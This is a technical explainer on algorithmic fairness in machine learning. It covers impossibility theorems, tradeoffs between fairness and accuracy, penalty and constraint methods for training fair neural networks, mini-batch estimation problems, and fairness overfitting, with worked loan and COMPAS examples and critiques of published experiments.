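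In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of slack systematically. With a five-point tolerance, they found many feasible combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues' findings are consistent with that proof, but they show that base rates can be "approximately equal" in this sense while differing by amounts that are common in practice.

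They also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and the US census. An optimizer had to select a fixed share of the people in a sample so that all three measures were nearly equal across groups, without lowering the PPV. It failed at every share in only 3 of 32 combinations of task and protected attribute. Whether it succeeded depended on more than the difference in base rates. For the German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, no share worked. For long commutes in New York, the base rates of the racial groups differed by slightly more but were closer to 50%, and any share from 5% to 55% worked.

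However, the optimizer had access to the true labels. The experiment shows that a fair selection exists, but a network given only the inputs may be unable to find it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to make such a selection.

The same distinction applies to COMPAS. With ProPublica's base rates, the identity allows a classifier with PPVs of 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, false negative rates of 55% and 51%, and false positive rates of about 26% and 21%. The 21-point gap in false positive rates was therefore not mathematically necessary if differences of about five points are acceptable. We would need data to know whether the questionnaire contains enough information to reach those numbers, and this classifier would also miss more than half of the people who were arrested again.

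### What demographic parity costs in accuracy

For demographic parity, the conflict with accuracy has an exact lower limit. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under this criterion

(error rate in A) + (error rate in B) ≥ |p_A − p_B|

where p_A and p_B are the base rates. To see why, let q be the shared rate of positive decisions. Each mistake moves a group's number of positive decisions away from its number of positive labels by at most one person, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between q and its base rate. The distances from q to p_A and from q to p_B add up to at least the distance between p_A and p_B.

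With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. The bound does not determine how the errors are split between the groups. A classifier that approves half of each group could classify everyone in the first group correctly and misclassify 30% of the second. If the second group makes up a tenth of the population, the overall error rate is only 3%.

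If a gap in approval rates remains, the minimum falls by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on census records of 45,222 American adults, using a network that predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. To move the network toward parity, they penalized it whenever a second network could infer a person's sex from the first network's internal features.

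| Strength of penalty | Gap in positive decisions | Minimum sum of error rates | Measured sum | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Closing most of the gap reduced overall accuracy by about one percentage point. The strongest penalty then added 3.5 points of error with almost no further gain in parity. The theorem does not explain that last increase, because the measured sums are well above the minimum it sets. A particular training method can produce much more error than the theorem requires.

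### Accuracy on which labels?

The bound applies to disagreements with the recorded labels, which are mistakes only if the labels are right. In the hiring example, 70% of both groups were qualified, but assessors recorded only 42% of group B as qualified. A classifier that accepts exactly the qualified applicants satisfies demographic parity. Measured against the records, its error rate is zero in group A and 28% in group B. The sum of these rates is the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows for base rates of 0.70 and 0.42, yet the measured loss of accuracy comes entirely from the assessors' errors.

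In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticize researchers for assuming that labels are biased when they design fair models, then trusting the same labels when they evaluate them. They added known amounts of bias to data, measured accuracy against the unbiased labels, and found that fairness often improved accuracy once they accounted for the bias. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion theoretically. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, they prove that there are always ideal data distributions on which one classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even if it appears to sacrifice accuracy on the available data.

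Neither result shows that a given application can be made fair without losing accuracy. An ideal distribution may exist in theory and still differ from the real population. NeurIPS's published reviews of Wick and colleagues' *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) include the objections that all the experiments in the submission used synthetic data, and that the proposed method, which learns partly from unlabeled examples, assumes those examples are fair. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiments, all the fairness-aware models except the one using unlabeled data did badly when the bias was in who entered the dataset. Reweighing the training examples corrected that selection bias but failed on biased labels.

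Whether treating equal shares of two groups actually lowers accuracy depends on why their recorded base rates differ. If a disease affects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, treating equal shares means leaving sick people untreated or treating healthy ones, so the loss is real. If doctors instead miss more cases in the second group, some or all of the measured loss comes from errors in the labels. The recorded labels look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a test given to everyone.

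### Limits that apply to every classifier

None of these proofs depends on the classifier being a neural network. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, for example, applies equally to a committee of loan officers. It holds even when the decision-maker knows the true probability of a positive label for every combination of inputs, so neither a larger network nor more data can remove the conflict.

The theorems also still allow many fairness goals. For example, a bank that wants only equal opportunity faces no contradiction, whatever the base rates. But training a deep network to meet even one such criterion is difficult for a separate reason. Neural networks require a general form of fairness-constrained training, in which the loss and the constraints are both uneven functions of the weights and the optimizer can only estimate them from samples. Kliachkin and colleagues know of no algorithm that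 is guaranteed to converge in this setting.

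## Adding fairness penalties and constraints to training

The most direct way to make a network fairer is to change what training minimizes. A bank that wants equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates in both groups, could look for the network with the lowest average loss that meets this condition. But the optimizer that trains the network cannot use these rates directly, because they are computed by counting decisions.

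### Replacing the count

An optimizer works by following the gradient, which tells it how the objective changes when each weight changes slightly. Take the approval rate in a group g with N_g members:

approval rate = (1/N_g) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) > 0.5]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a small change in the weights raises an applicant's score from 0.42 to 0.43, the bank still refuses the loan and the approval rate stays the same. The rate jumps only when someone's score crosses 0.5, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimizer no direction in which to adjust the weights.

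The usual solution is a surrogate, a smooth quantity that replaces the rate during training. The simplest surrogate uses each applicant's score in place of the decision, so the approval rate becomes the average score. For the bank with 200 applicants, the average score is 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B, so the surrogate gap is 10 points, while the real gap in approvals is 20. A surrogate can also miss almost all of a gap. If half of group A scores 0.9, the other half scores 0.1 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the average scores differ by one point and the approval rates differ by 50.

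Another common surrogate is the hinge, max(0, 1 + z), where z is the network's output before it is converted to a score. The hinge is never smaller than the count it replaces, so a limit on the hinge also limits the real rate. But the hinge can be a very loose bound. For the bank's group A, it gives an "approval rate" of 149%, when the real one is 60%. Kliachkin and colleagues use the training loss itself as the surrogate. Their version of equal opportunity limits the difference in average loss between the truly positive members of the two groups.

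### Two ways to add the term

Let L(θ) be the average loss for weights θ, and u(θ) the surrogate gap between the groups. A penalty adds the gap to the loss with a fixed weight c:

minimize L(θ) + c × u(θ)

A constraint puts a limit ε on the gap:

minimize L(θ) subject to u(θ) ≤ ε

A penalty adds a measure of unfairness to the training loss, with a weight the developer chooses, and the size of the remaining gap is known only after training. A constraint instead lets the developer set the largest acceptable gap in advance, then measure how much meeting it raises the loss.

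If the loss and the gap are both convex (bowl-shaped), some value of c leads to the same solution as the constraint. In neural networks they are not convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which no c works. A single number x between 0 and π/2 replaces the weights. The loss is cos(x) and the gap is sin(x), so raising x lowers the loss and widens the gap. With a limit of 0.5 on the gap, the best choice is x ≈ 0.52, where the loss is about 0.87. But the penalized loss, cos(x) + c × sin(x), is arch-shaped, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the gap is 1. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, where the gap is zero and the loss is at its maximum.

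A large c also causes a numerical problem. *An objective-function-free algorithm for nonconvex stochastic optimization* (2026) notes that developers sometimes need a very large penalty weight to get close to the desired limit, and that this can make training extremely slow.

### The constraint as a game

The standard way to impose a constraint is to let the penalty weight change during training. Write it as λ and treat it as a price on violations:

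L(θ) + λ × (u(θ) − ε)

Two players act on this expression. One adjusts the weights to make it small. The other adjusts the price to make it large, by moving λ in proportion to the violation and never letting it fall below zero:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (u(θ) − ε))

Suppose the step size η is 2 and the limit on the gap is 5 percentage points. A gap of 20 points raises the penalty weight by 0.30, and a gap of 2 points lowers it by 0.06. The weight therefore keeps rising until the penalty is large enough that training reduces the gap.

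*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the first player's task is ordinary classification with adjusted losses. For demographic parity, the penalty raises the loss for every approval in the group with more approvals and lowers it for every approval in the other. In the bank example, if the network can tell the groups apart and the objective is the error rate, the first player minimizes its total loss at penalty weight λ by approving applicants from A with scores above 0.5 + λ and those from B with scores above 0.5 − λ.

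### Why the game can cycle

The bank's network gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose the constraint is that A's approval rate must not exceed B's, and the step size η is 0.1. At first the bank approves 60% of A and 40% of B, so the penalty weight rises by 0.02 each round. The approval rates stay the same until the weight passes 0.20, when B's threshold drops below 0.3 and the bank approves everyone in B. The gap is now 40 points in B's favor, so the weight falls by 0.04, B's threshold goes back above 0.3, and the approval rates return to 60% and 40%. Training keeps alternating between the two classifiers, with two rounds of the first for every round of the second, and the developer gets an unfair classifier whichever one they stop at.

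The bank can solve this problem by choosing between the two classifiers at random. If it uses the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, it approves 60% of each group on average. Its accuracy is 71%, compared with 75% before the constraint. Without randomizing, a classifier that uses these scores can give equal approval rates only by approving everyone, with 55% accuracy, or no one, with 45%.

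A drawback of a random mixture is that applicants with the same score can get different decisions. An applicant from B with a score of 0.3 has a one-in-three chance of getting a loan, while an applicant from A with the same score never gets one. Agarwal and colleagues accept that some users will prefer a single classifier, even if it is less accurate or slightly violates the constraint.

They prove that the average of all rounds approaches the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraint, assuming that a learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest total loss in every round. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for a neural network, and the experiments used logistic regression and decision trees. In the worst case, with two groups, the method can take about 257,000 rounds, each training a new classifier, to guarantee that each group's approval rate on the training data is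 within about 12 percentage points of the overall rate.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, adapted the game to models trained by gradients. Only the player who sets the model's weights needs a gradient, so that player works with a surrogate. The player who sets the penalty only has to measure the gap, and can do so by counting the model's actual decisions. They also proved that a mixture never needs more than m + 1 models for m constraints, which is why two classifiers were enough for the bank. A small linear program chooses which of the models saved during training to use, and with what probabilities.

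One of their tests trained a small neural network on the COMPAS data, with the constraint that the true positive rate for Black, white, male or female defendants could exceed the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points. The table gives results on the training data. "Violation" is the largest excess over that limit.

| Method | Error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30.6% | 11.5 points |
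| Hinge for both players, last model | 28.8% | 12.8 points |
| Hinge for both players, mixture | 37.1% | 0 |
| Real counts for the price, last model | 30.2% | 4.1 points |
| Real counts for the price, mixture | 31.3% | 0.04 points |

With the hinge for both players, the last model violated the limit by more than the model from standard training did, and the mixture met the limit but was much less accurate. With real counts, the mixture almost exactly met the limit with less than one extra percentage point of error. A simpler variant also produced a single network that met the limit with 31.1% error, so randomization was not necessary here. No theorem covers that variant, and the guarantee for the main method again assumes a perfect optimizer, which Cotter and colleagues replaced with ordinary gradient steps. A network that meets the limit on the training data may also violate it on new data.

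*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method of Agarwal and colleagues to more than two classes and to several fairness criteria at once. Its version of demographic parity requires each class to be assigned at the same rate in every group, so nobody has to decide which outcome is favorable. The paper reports fairness improvements of up to 92% in tests on ten tabular datasets, seven of which have more than two classes. The impossibility theorems still apply when criteria are combined, and Agarwal and colleagues had warned that their guarantees become meaningless if the criteria contradict each other.

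### What a mini-batch can measure

So far, both players have had access to the whole dataset. In practice, an optimizer estimates each step from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data. This works well for the average loss, since every example contributes to it. It works less well for a group's true positive rate, which depends only on the positive members of that group.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the data and 20% of its members are positive. A batch of 128 contains on average about 13 people from the group, of whom 2.6 are positive. About one batch in 13 contains no positives from the group, so the rate among its positives is undefined. With three positives, the measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

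Errors in the measured gap do not cancel out if the penalty depends on the gap's size. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, and a batch gives the exact rate for the larger group but contains only three positives from the smaller one. The measured gap is then about 20 points on average, although the real gap is zero. Training therefore penalizes the model for noise, and one way to reduce the penalty is to give everyone similar scores. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its own unfairness penalty is biased in this way when computed from a sample, and notes that a single example provides no meaningful estimate.

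Larger batches are the simplest remedy. *fairret* (2023), which provides ready-made fairness penalties for neural networks, reports that one penalty was mostly meaningless when computed on very small batches, but at a batch size of about 1,024 it came close to its value on all 39,133 test cases. The experiments used batches of 4,096 to be safe. In the example above, a batch of 4,096 would contain about 82 positives from the small group, so an 80% rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

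Developers can also change the mix of groups in each batch. Drawing half of a 128-person batch from the small group raises the expected number of positives to about 13. *FairBatch* (2020) adjusts the mix as training proceeds, and explains that this has the same effect as weighting the groups differently in the loss.

Some methods tolerate small batches better than these calculations suggest. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) rewrites its penalty so that small batches give usable gradients. With logistic regression on census data, batches of four did almost as well as the full dataset. *FairGrad* (2022) found that linear models trained on celebrity photographs were consistently fair at every batch size, though it recommends large batches because their results vary less. Both tests used simple models, so they are weak evidence about deep networks.

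A constraint helps with the bias that comes from measuring the fairness gap on batches, but not with the noise. If the weight on the constraint responds to the signed gap, overestimates in some batches offset underestimates in others. But the weight still fluctuates from batch to batch, which Ramirez and colleagues list among the main unsolved problems of constrained training. Requiring every batch to be fair is also stricter than requiring the whole dataset to be fair. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), which builds the fairness requirement into the network's final layer, warns that this can restrict the model too much when batches are small, and instead tracks the gap across all batches so far.

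### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared several algorithms for constrained training, using US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first experiment used data on 17,917 people from Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white groups. In the white group, 30.8% earned more than $50,000, compared with 20.7% in the non-white group. The network had two hidden layers and did not receive race as an input. The constraint allowed the average loss of the two groups to differ by at most 0.005. To estimate that difference, each batch included equal numbers from both groups.

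They tested four algorithms:

- **Stochastic Ghost** solves a small optimization problem at each step, to find a direction that lowers the loss without breaking an approximate version of the constraint. It combines batches of random sizes to keep the estimate unbiased.
- **ALM**, the augmented Lagrangian method, plays the game with prices and adds a penalty on the squared violation. Because the gradient of a square multiplies two estimates, it draws a separate sample for each.
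- **SSL-ALM** also pulls the weights toward a running average of their earlier values, to smooth the path.
- **Switching Subgradient** measures the gap at each step. If the gap is within a tolerance, it takes a step to lower the loss, and otherwise it takes a step to lower the gap.

For comparison, they trained a network without any fairness term and one with a *fairret* penalty on differences in accuracy. The table shows averages over ten runs on test data. The three fairness columns show how far the groups are from their common average, so zero means equality. Independence corresponds to demographic parity, separation to equalized odds, and sufficiency to equal predictive values.

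| Method | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 21.1% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 23.9% |
| ALM | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 22.3% |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 21.2% |

SSL-ALM had the best overall result. It reduced the separation gap by about 30% and the independence gap by about 15%, but raised error by 1.4 points. Stochastic Ghost varied so much between runs that its gain in separation could be due to chance. Kliachkin and colleagues say that ALM and SSL-ALM both improve all three fairness measures, including on test data, but in the table ALM's sufficiency gap on test data is more than three times that of standard training. That figure may be a misprint, since ALM's sufficiency gap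 on the training data was only 0.057.

Switching Subgradient satisfied the constraint better than any other method, yet its independence and separation gaps were slightly larger than with no constraint. The constraint was a surrogate that limited the difference in loss between the two groups, and groups can have equal average losses even when the network treats them very differently. The algorithm also reduced the loss poorly, so the groups' losses were similar partly because the network fit both groups badly.

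The second experiment used data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. Standard training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A penalty with a well-chosen weight met every limit on the training data but eventually exceeded one of them on the test data. Three constrained algorithms stayed within the limits, and the penalty and the constraints performed comparably overall.

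### Why there is no general guarantee

A convergence proof has to handle non-convex functions that the algorithm can only estimate from samples, an inequality constraint, and the kink in max(0, t), where the gradient is undefined. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the recent algorithms and found that each proof fails to cover at least one of these. The theory behind SSL-ALM covers only linear constraints, and the theory behind Stochastic Ghost requires smooth functions. The theory behind Switching Subgradient allows kinks, but only in functions that are close to convex in a precise sense. Kliachkin and colleagues therefore ran all of these algorithms under conditions that no existing convergence proof covers.

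Their statement that no algorithm has guarantees applies to this general setting. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) proves that, for a wide enough two-layer network, gradient steps can reach a nearly optimal solution that nearly satisfies the constraints. The proof fixes the second layer and keeps the first close to its random starting values, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. It does not extend to deep networks of ordinary width. Researchers continue to propose new algorithms, such as the one in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026).

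### Are constraints better than penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use a constraint whenever a requirement is not negotiable. Their practical argument is that penalty weights are hard to tune. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The smaller ones left the average at 54% or less, and the larger ones overshot to 75% or more. They then imposed the requirement as a constraint, which meant adjusting the weight during training. With the same 20 values as step sizes for that adjustment, 15 runs hit the target. Accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight. But adjusting the weight made each run only about 5% slower, so a few extra attempts at tuning a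 penalty would take more time.

The tuning results from Oklahoma partly support this. When Kliachkin and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 2 to 4, the loss on validation data, a separate sample for choosing settings, rose from 0.42 to 0.68. An untrained network has a loss of about 0.7, so the stronger penalty prevented almost all learning. Across twelve settings of ALM and SSL-ALM, the loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46. But a penalty weight of 1 gave a lower loss than the chosen SSL-ALM setting (0.41 versus 0.45), though with a larger average violation (0.010 versus 0.007). For the main comparison, they used a weight of 3 because they had tuned the penalty to satisfy the constraint. A milder penalty might have looked more competitive. The evidence so far suggests that constraints are easier to set than penalties, but it doesn't show that they reliably produce fairer networks.

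Constraints also need tuning. In the example with cos(x) and sin(x), the basic game fails to converge. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes the weight on the constraint respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total, and the amount of damping is another setting to choose. With enough damping, the game converged to the correct solution for every limit they tried.

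They also argue that limits make developers more accountable. Lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 5 points to 10 is a visible change that others can question. Cotter and colleagues similarly argue that in projects with many goals, a required rate means the same thing however many other requirements there are, while the effect of each penalty weight depends on the others. However, this advantage depends on what the limit applies to. A bank that promises a loss difference below 0.005 has promised nothing about approvals. To make a promise that applicants can check, it has to state the limit in terms of actual decisions and measure those decisions when it sets the penalty weight.

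## Why fairness reached in training is lost on new data

A bank's network may keep the gap between groups in its actual decisions within a set limit for the people in the training data, but exceed that limit for the next thousand applicants. Researchers call this fairness overfitting, and large neural networks are especially prone to it.

### A penalty with nothing left to correct

Let δ be the amount by which a group's error rate rises from the training data to new data. The gap between two groups on new data is then

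gap on new data = (training error in A − training error in B) + (δ_A − δ_B)

A penalty on error rates acts on the first bracket. In a large network that has fit its training data, that bracket is close to zero with or without the penalty, so the gap on new data comes almost entirely from the second. The smaller group usually has the larger δ, because the network can memorize its few members without learning a rule that fits other people like them. For the worst group in the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, δ was almost 59 points.

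Demographic parity differs because a network can fit every training label and still violate it. A network that fits every label of the 200 loan applicants approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, so a penalty on approval rates still has a 10-point gap to close. But the network can close it by changing its decisions for particular people in the training data, which may not close the gap for new applicants. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared standard training with three fairness penalties on the COMPAS data. With all four methods, the fairness gap was wider on test data than on training data, particularly when the training set was small. Some penalties slightly reduced this difference between test and training data, while others made it up to twice as large as with standard training.

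For demographic parity, they also prove an upper limit on this difference. It grows with how strongly the weights depend on the particular people in the training data, and with the quantity

1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. For 1,000 people this is about 0.004 if the groups are equal and 0.011 if they number 900 and 100, so imbalance alone makes the limit almost three times as loose.

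### The X-ray experiment

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it further to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

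| Training method | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on unequal rates of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Penalty on unequal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Minimizing the loss of the worse-off sex | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

The network had memorized much of its training data. For consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its AUC was 0.996 on the training data and about 0.68 on the validation data. It made so few mistakes on the training data that its results for the two sexes looked equal before any penalty was added. On the test data, the gap between the sexes was almost twice as wide with the equalized-odds penalty as with standard training, and only the equal-loss penalty narrowed it.

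Cherepanova and colleagues tried to fix this by computing the penalty on held-out data, where the network still makes mistakes. With all three penalties, the test gaps (0.054, 0.062 and 0.091) were wider than with standard training. They suspect that the network overfits to the held-out data too. The penalties were also poor surrogates for the AUC gap, which rose slightly even on the data used to compute the penalty.

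However, the test set has only 234 X-rays, about 105 of them from women. If 20 of those women had a given condition, a measured AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could easily produce a change from 0.047 to 0.087. The validation set is about 190 times larger, and there the gap was 0.007 both with standard training and with the equalized-odds penalty, which left little for a penalty to correct. The X-ray results are therefore reasonable evidence that the penalties did not help, but weak evidence that they made the network less fair.

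### The face recognition experiment

The face recognition results are more convincing, because the initial gap was larger and the test set had 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people. The networks learned from photographs of other celebrities, then identified each person in the test set by finding the closest match among a set of reference photographs. With standard training, the larger of the two networks correctly identified 94.9% of the photographs of men and 90.7% of those of women, even though women made up 56% of the people in the data.

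The smaller network did have a training gap for the penalty to correct, with accuracy of 97.7% for men and 94.7% for women. An equal-loss penalty brought both to about 80%, but the gap on new people shrank only from 4.6 to 4.3 points. Doubling the penalty weight cut training accuracy to about a third and still left a gap of 4.0 points. So a penalty can fail even when it changes the network substantially, because the equality it produces may hold only for the people in the training data.

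Cherepanova and colleagues then changed the margin, a training setting that controls how clearly the network must separate one person from everyone else. They raised it from 0.35 to 0.75 for women and left it unchanged for men. In the larger network, the results were:

| Data | Gap before | Gap after | Women's accuracy before | Women's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: new photographs of people in the training data | 6.3 | 1.4 | 82.7% | 86.1% |
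| Test: people not in the training data | 4.2 | 8.1 | 90.7% | 85.7% |

The larger margin almost doubled the gap for unfamiliar people. A developer who checked only new photographs of familiar people would have concluded that it nearly solved the problem.

They also trained the network, as Zhao and Gordon did, so that a second network could not infer a person's sex from its internal features. The second network's accuracy fell from 97% to chance, but the effect on fairness depended on whose features the method altered. When it altered women's features, the accuracy gap between men and women widened from 4.6 to 8.4 points. When it altered men's, the gap narrowed to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. The gap narrowed because men lost more accuracy than women did, which is known as levelling down.

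Cherepanova and colleagues did better with a much cruder method, giving a random share of the men's training photographs the name of another man. When they mislabeled half of these photographs, the larger network's accuracy on new people was 93.2% for men and 91.4% for women. The gap fell from 4.2 to 1.8 points, and women's accuracy rose slightly. The same idea failed on the X-rays, where flipping labels lowered the average AUC on validation data for both sexes and changed the gap unpredictably. For both experiments, they report a single result per setting, with no measure of how much retraining the network would change it.

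### Unfairness that moves to another group

Fairness gerrymandering means achieving parity on the groups that someone checked while moving the unfairness to groups that nobody checked. Suppose a bank has 100 young and 100 old applicants of each sex:

| | Young men | Old men | Young women | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 approved | 60 approved | 40 approved | 40 approved |
| After a penalty on the gap between the sexes | 70 approved | 30 approved | 70 approved | 30 approved |

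With the penalty, the bank approves half of the men and half of the women, but the penalty has also created a 40-point gap between young and old applicants where there was none. Adding a penalty for age can still leave gaps between subgroups. If the bank approved 80 young men, 20 old men, 20 young women and 80 old women, both sexes and both age groups would have an approval rate of 50%, but young men would be four times as likely to get a loan as young women.

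Cherepanova and colleagues think large networks are especially vulnerable because their decision boundaries are flexible. Similar images lie close together in the network's internal features, so a small shift in the boundary can change the decision for a cluster of people of the same age or skin tone. In the X-ray experiment, the equal-loss penalty cut the test gap between the sexes for consolidation from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew. The age result is again uncertain, because splitting 234 X-rays by age leaves few in each group.

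The face recognition networks provide better evidence. On a separate set of photographs with race labels, the network with the larger margin for women was less accurate than the original for all four racial groups. Its accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian people, who already had the lowest accuracy, and by 2.6 points for Indian people. An auditor can look for such losses by checking more combinations of attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, and many will have too few people to measure accuracy reliably.

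### Stopping the network from fitting everything

If a penalty stops working because the training error reaches zero, one solution is to keep the error above zero. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues tested this in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) with MinDiff, a fairness penalty in Google's TensorFlow software. Among people whose true label is positive, MinDiff penalizes differences between the two groups' score distributions. Once the network gives all of these people a score near 1, the distributions match and the penalty disappears.

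In one experiment, researchers trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and measured the gap in false negative rates between blond men and blond women. In a network too small to fit its training data, the strongest fairness penalty reduced the test gap from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points. In the largest network, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6 points, well within the variation between runs. After about 20,000 training steps, an overparameterized network, one with enough weights to fit its training data almost perfectly, had zero loss and no gap on the training photographs, so the penalty had no further effect.

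Veldanda and colleagues then combined MinDiff with several forms of regularization. Early stopping ends training before the network has memorized everything. Weight decay penalizes large weights. Flooding replaces the training loss L with

|L − b| + b

for a chosen level b. If b is 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.06, the formula gives 0.14, so the optimizer raises the loss again and the network keeps making some mistakes for the penalty to act on.

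With a separate threshold for each sex, chosen to keep the gap within 10 points, the largest network had an error of 5.76% with standard training and 6.07% with MinDiff alone. The error fell to 4.70% when MinDiff was combined with early stopping and 4.67% when it was combined with flooding. The table of these results doesn't include regularization without MinDiff, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from MinDiff. Flooding helped little on the Waterbirds images, where early stopping and weight decay worked better, so developers have to find a suitable form of regularization for each dataset.

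### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

The groups are usually combinations of label and attribute, such as blond men. During training, the optimizer pays most attention to whichever group currently has the highest loss. If every group's loss reaches zero, however, the worst loss and the average loss are both zero, and Group DRO has no advantage over standard training. Sagawa and colleagues found exactly this on the celebrity photographs:

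| Regularization | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Much stronger weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

With a weight penalty 1,000 times the usual strength, the network can no longer fit every training example, so the objective determines which groups it misclassifies most. Standard training sacrifices accuracy on the rare group. Group DRO keeps that group's training accuracy at 93.4%, and most of that accuracy carries over to new photographs. Without a fairness objective, the stronger penalty lowered the worst group's accuracy, so neither the penalty nor Group DRO works on its own here.

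The pattern has exceptions. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with the usual regularization raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the networks trained with and without it both fit the training images perfectly. For BERT, a pretrained language model, a stronger weight penalty did not help, but Group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% on a task that involves judging whether two sentences contradict each other.

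Even with strong regularization, small groups lose more accuracy on new data than large ones. In one Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss before choosing the group with the highest loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. A group one-hundredth the size of another gets ten times the addition, so training reduces its loss further.

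Cherepanova and colleagues tried to minimize the loss of the worse-off sex. This had a much smaller effect, narrowing the face recognition gap only from 4.6 to 4.2 points, possibly because they did not combine it with unusually strong regularization.

### Larger margins for small groups

Another approach is to leave some distance between the decision boundary and the members of small groups, so that new members who differ slightly still fall on the correct side. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, start from an observation about networks trained on the celebrity photographs: between training and test data, equalized odds worsened more than ten times as much as the error rate. Their method subtracts a margin Δ from the score of the correct class before computing the loss, so the network has to get each case right by at least Δ to achieve a low loss:

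Δ = C/ñ^(1/4) + extra margin for the smaller group

Here ñ is the number of examples in the class, adjusted for how they divide between the groups. If ñ is 16 times smaller, the first term is twice as large. The network needs group labels only during training.

They added these margins to a version of the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the original version violated equalized odds by 6.7% on the training photographs and 20.3% on the test photographs. With the margins, the violations were 5.3% and 2.8%. Margins based only on class size, without regard to group, gave a violation of 5.4% on the test photographs.

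Two details make the improvement less impressive. Deng and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its results on the test data, which favors a method with more settings to tune. Their main measure also averages the unfairness with an error rate that weights both classes equally. Calculated from the published figures, that error rate was about 10.7% with the margins and 7.7% without, so accuracy fell by about three points as fairness improved. On census data with a much simpler model, the margins cut the fairness violation from 6.7% to 2.8%, but on a Dutch dataset they made almost no difference.

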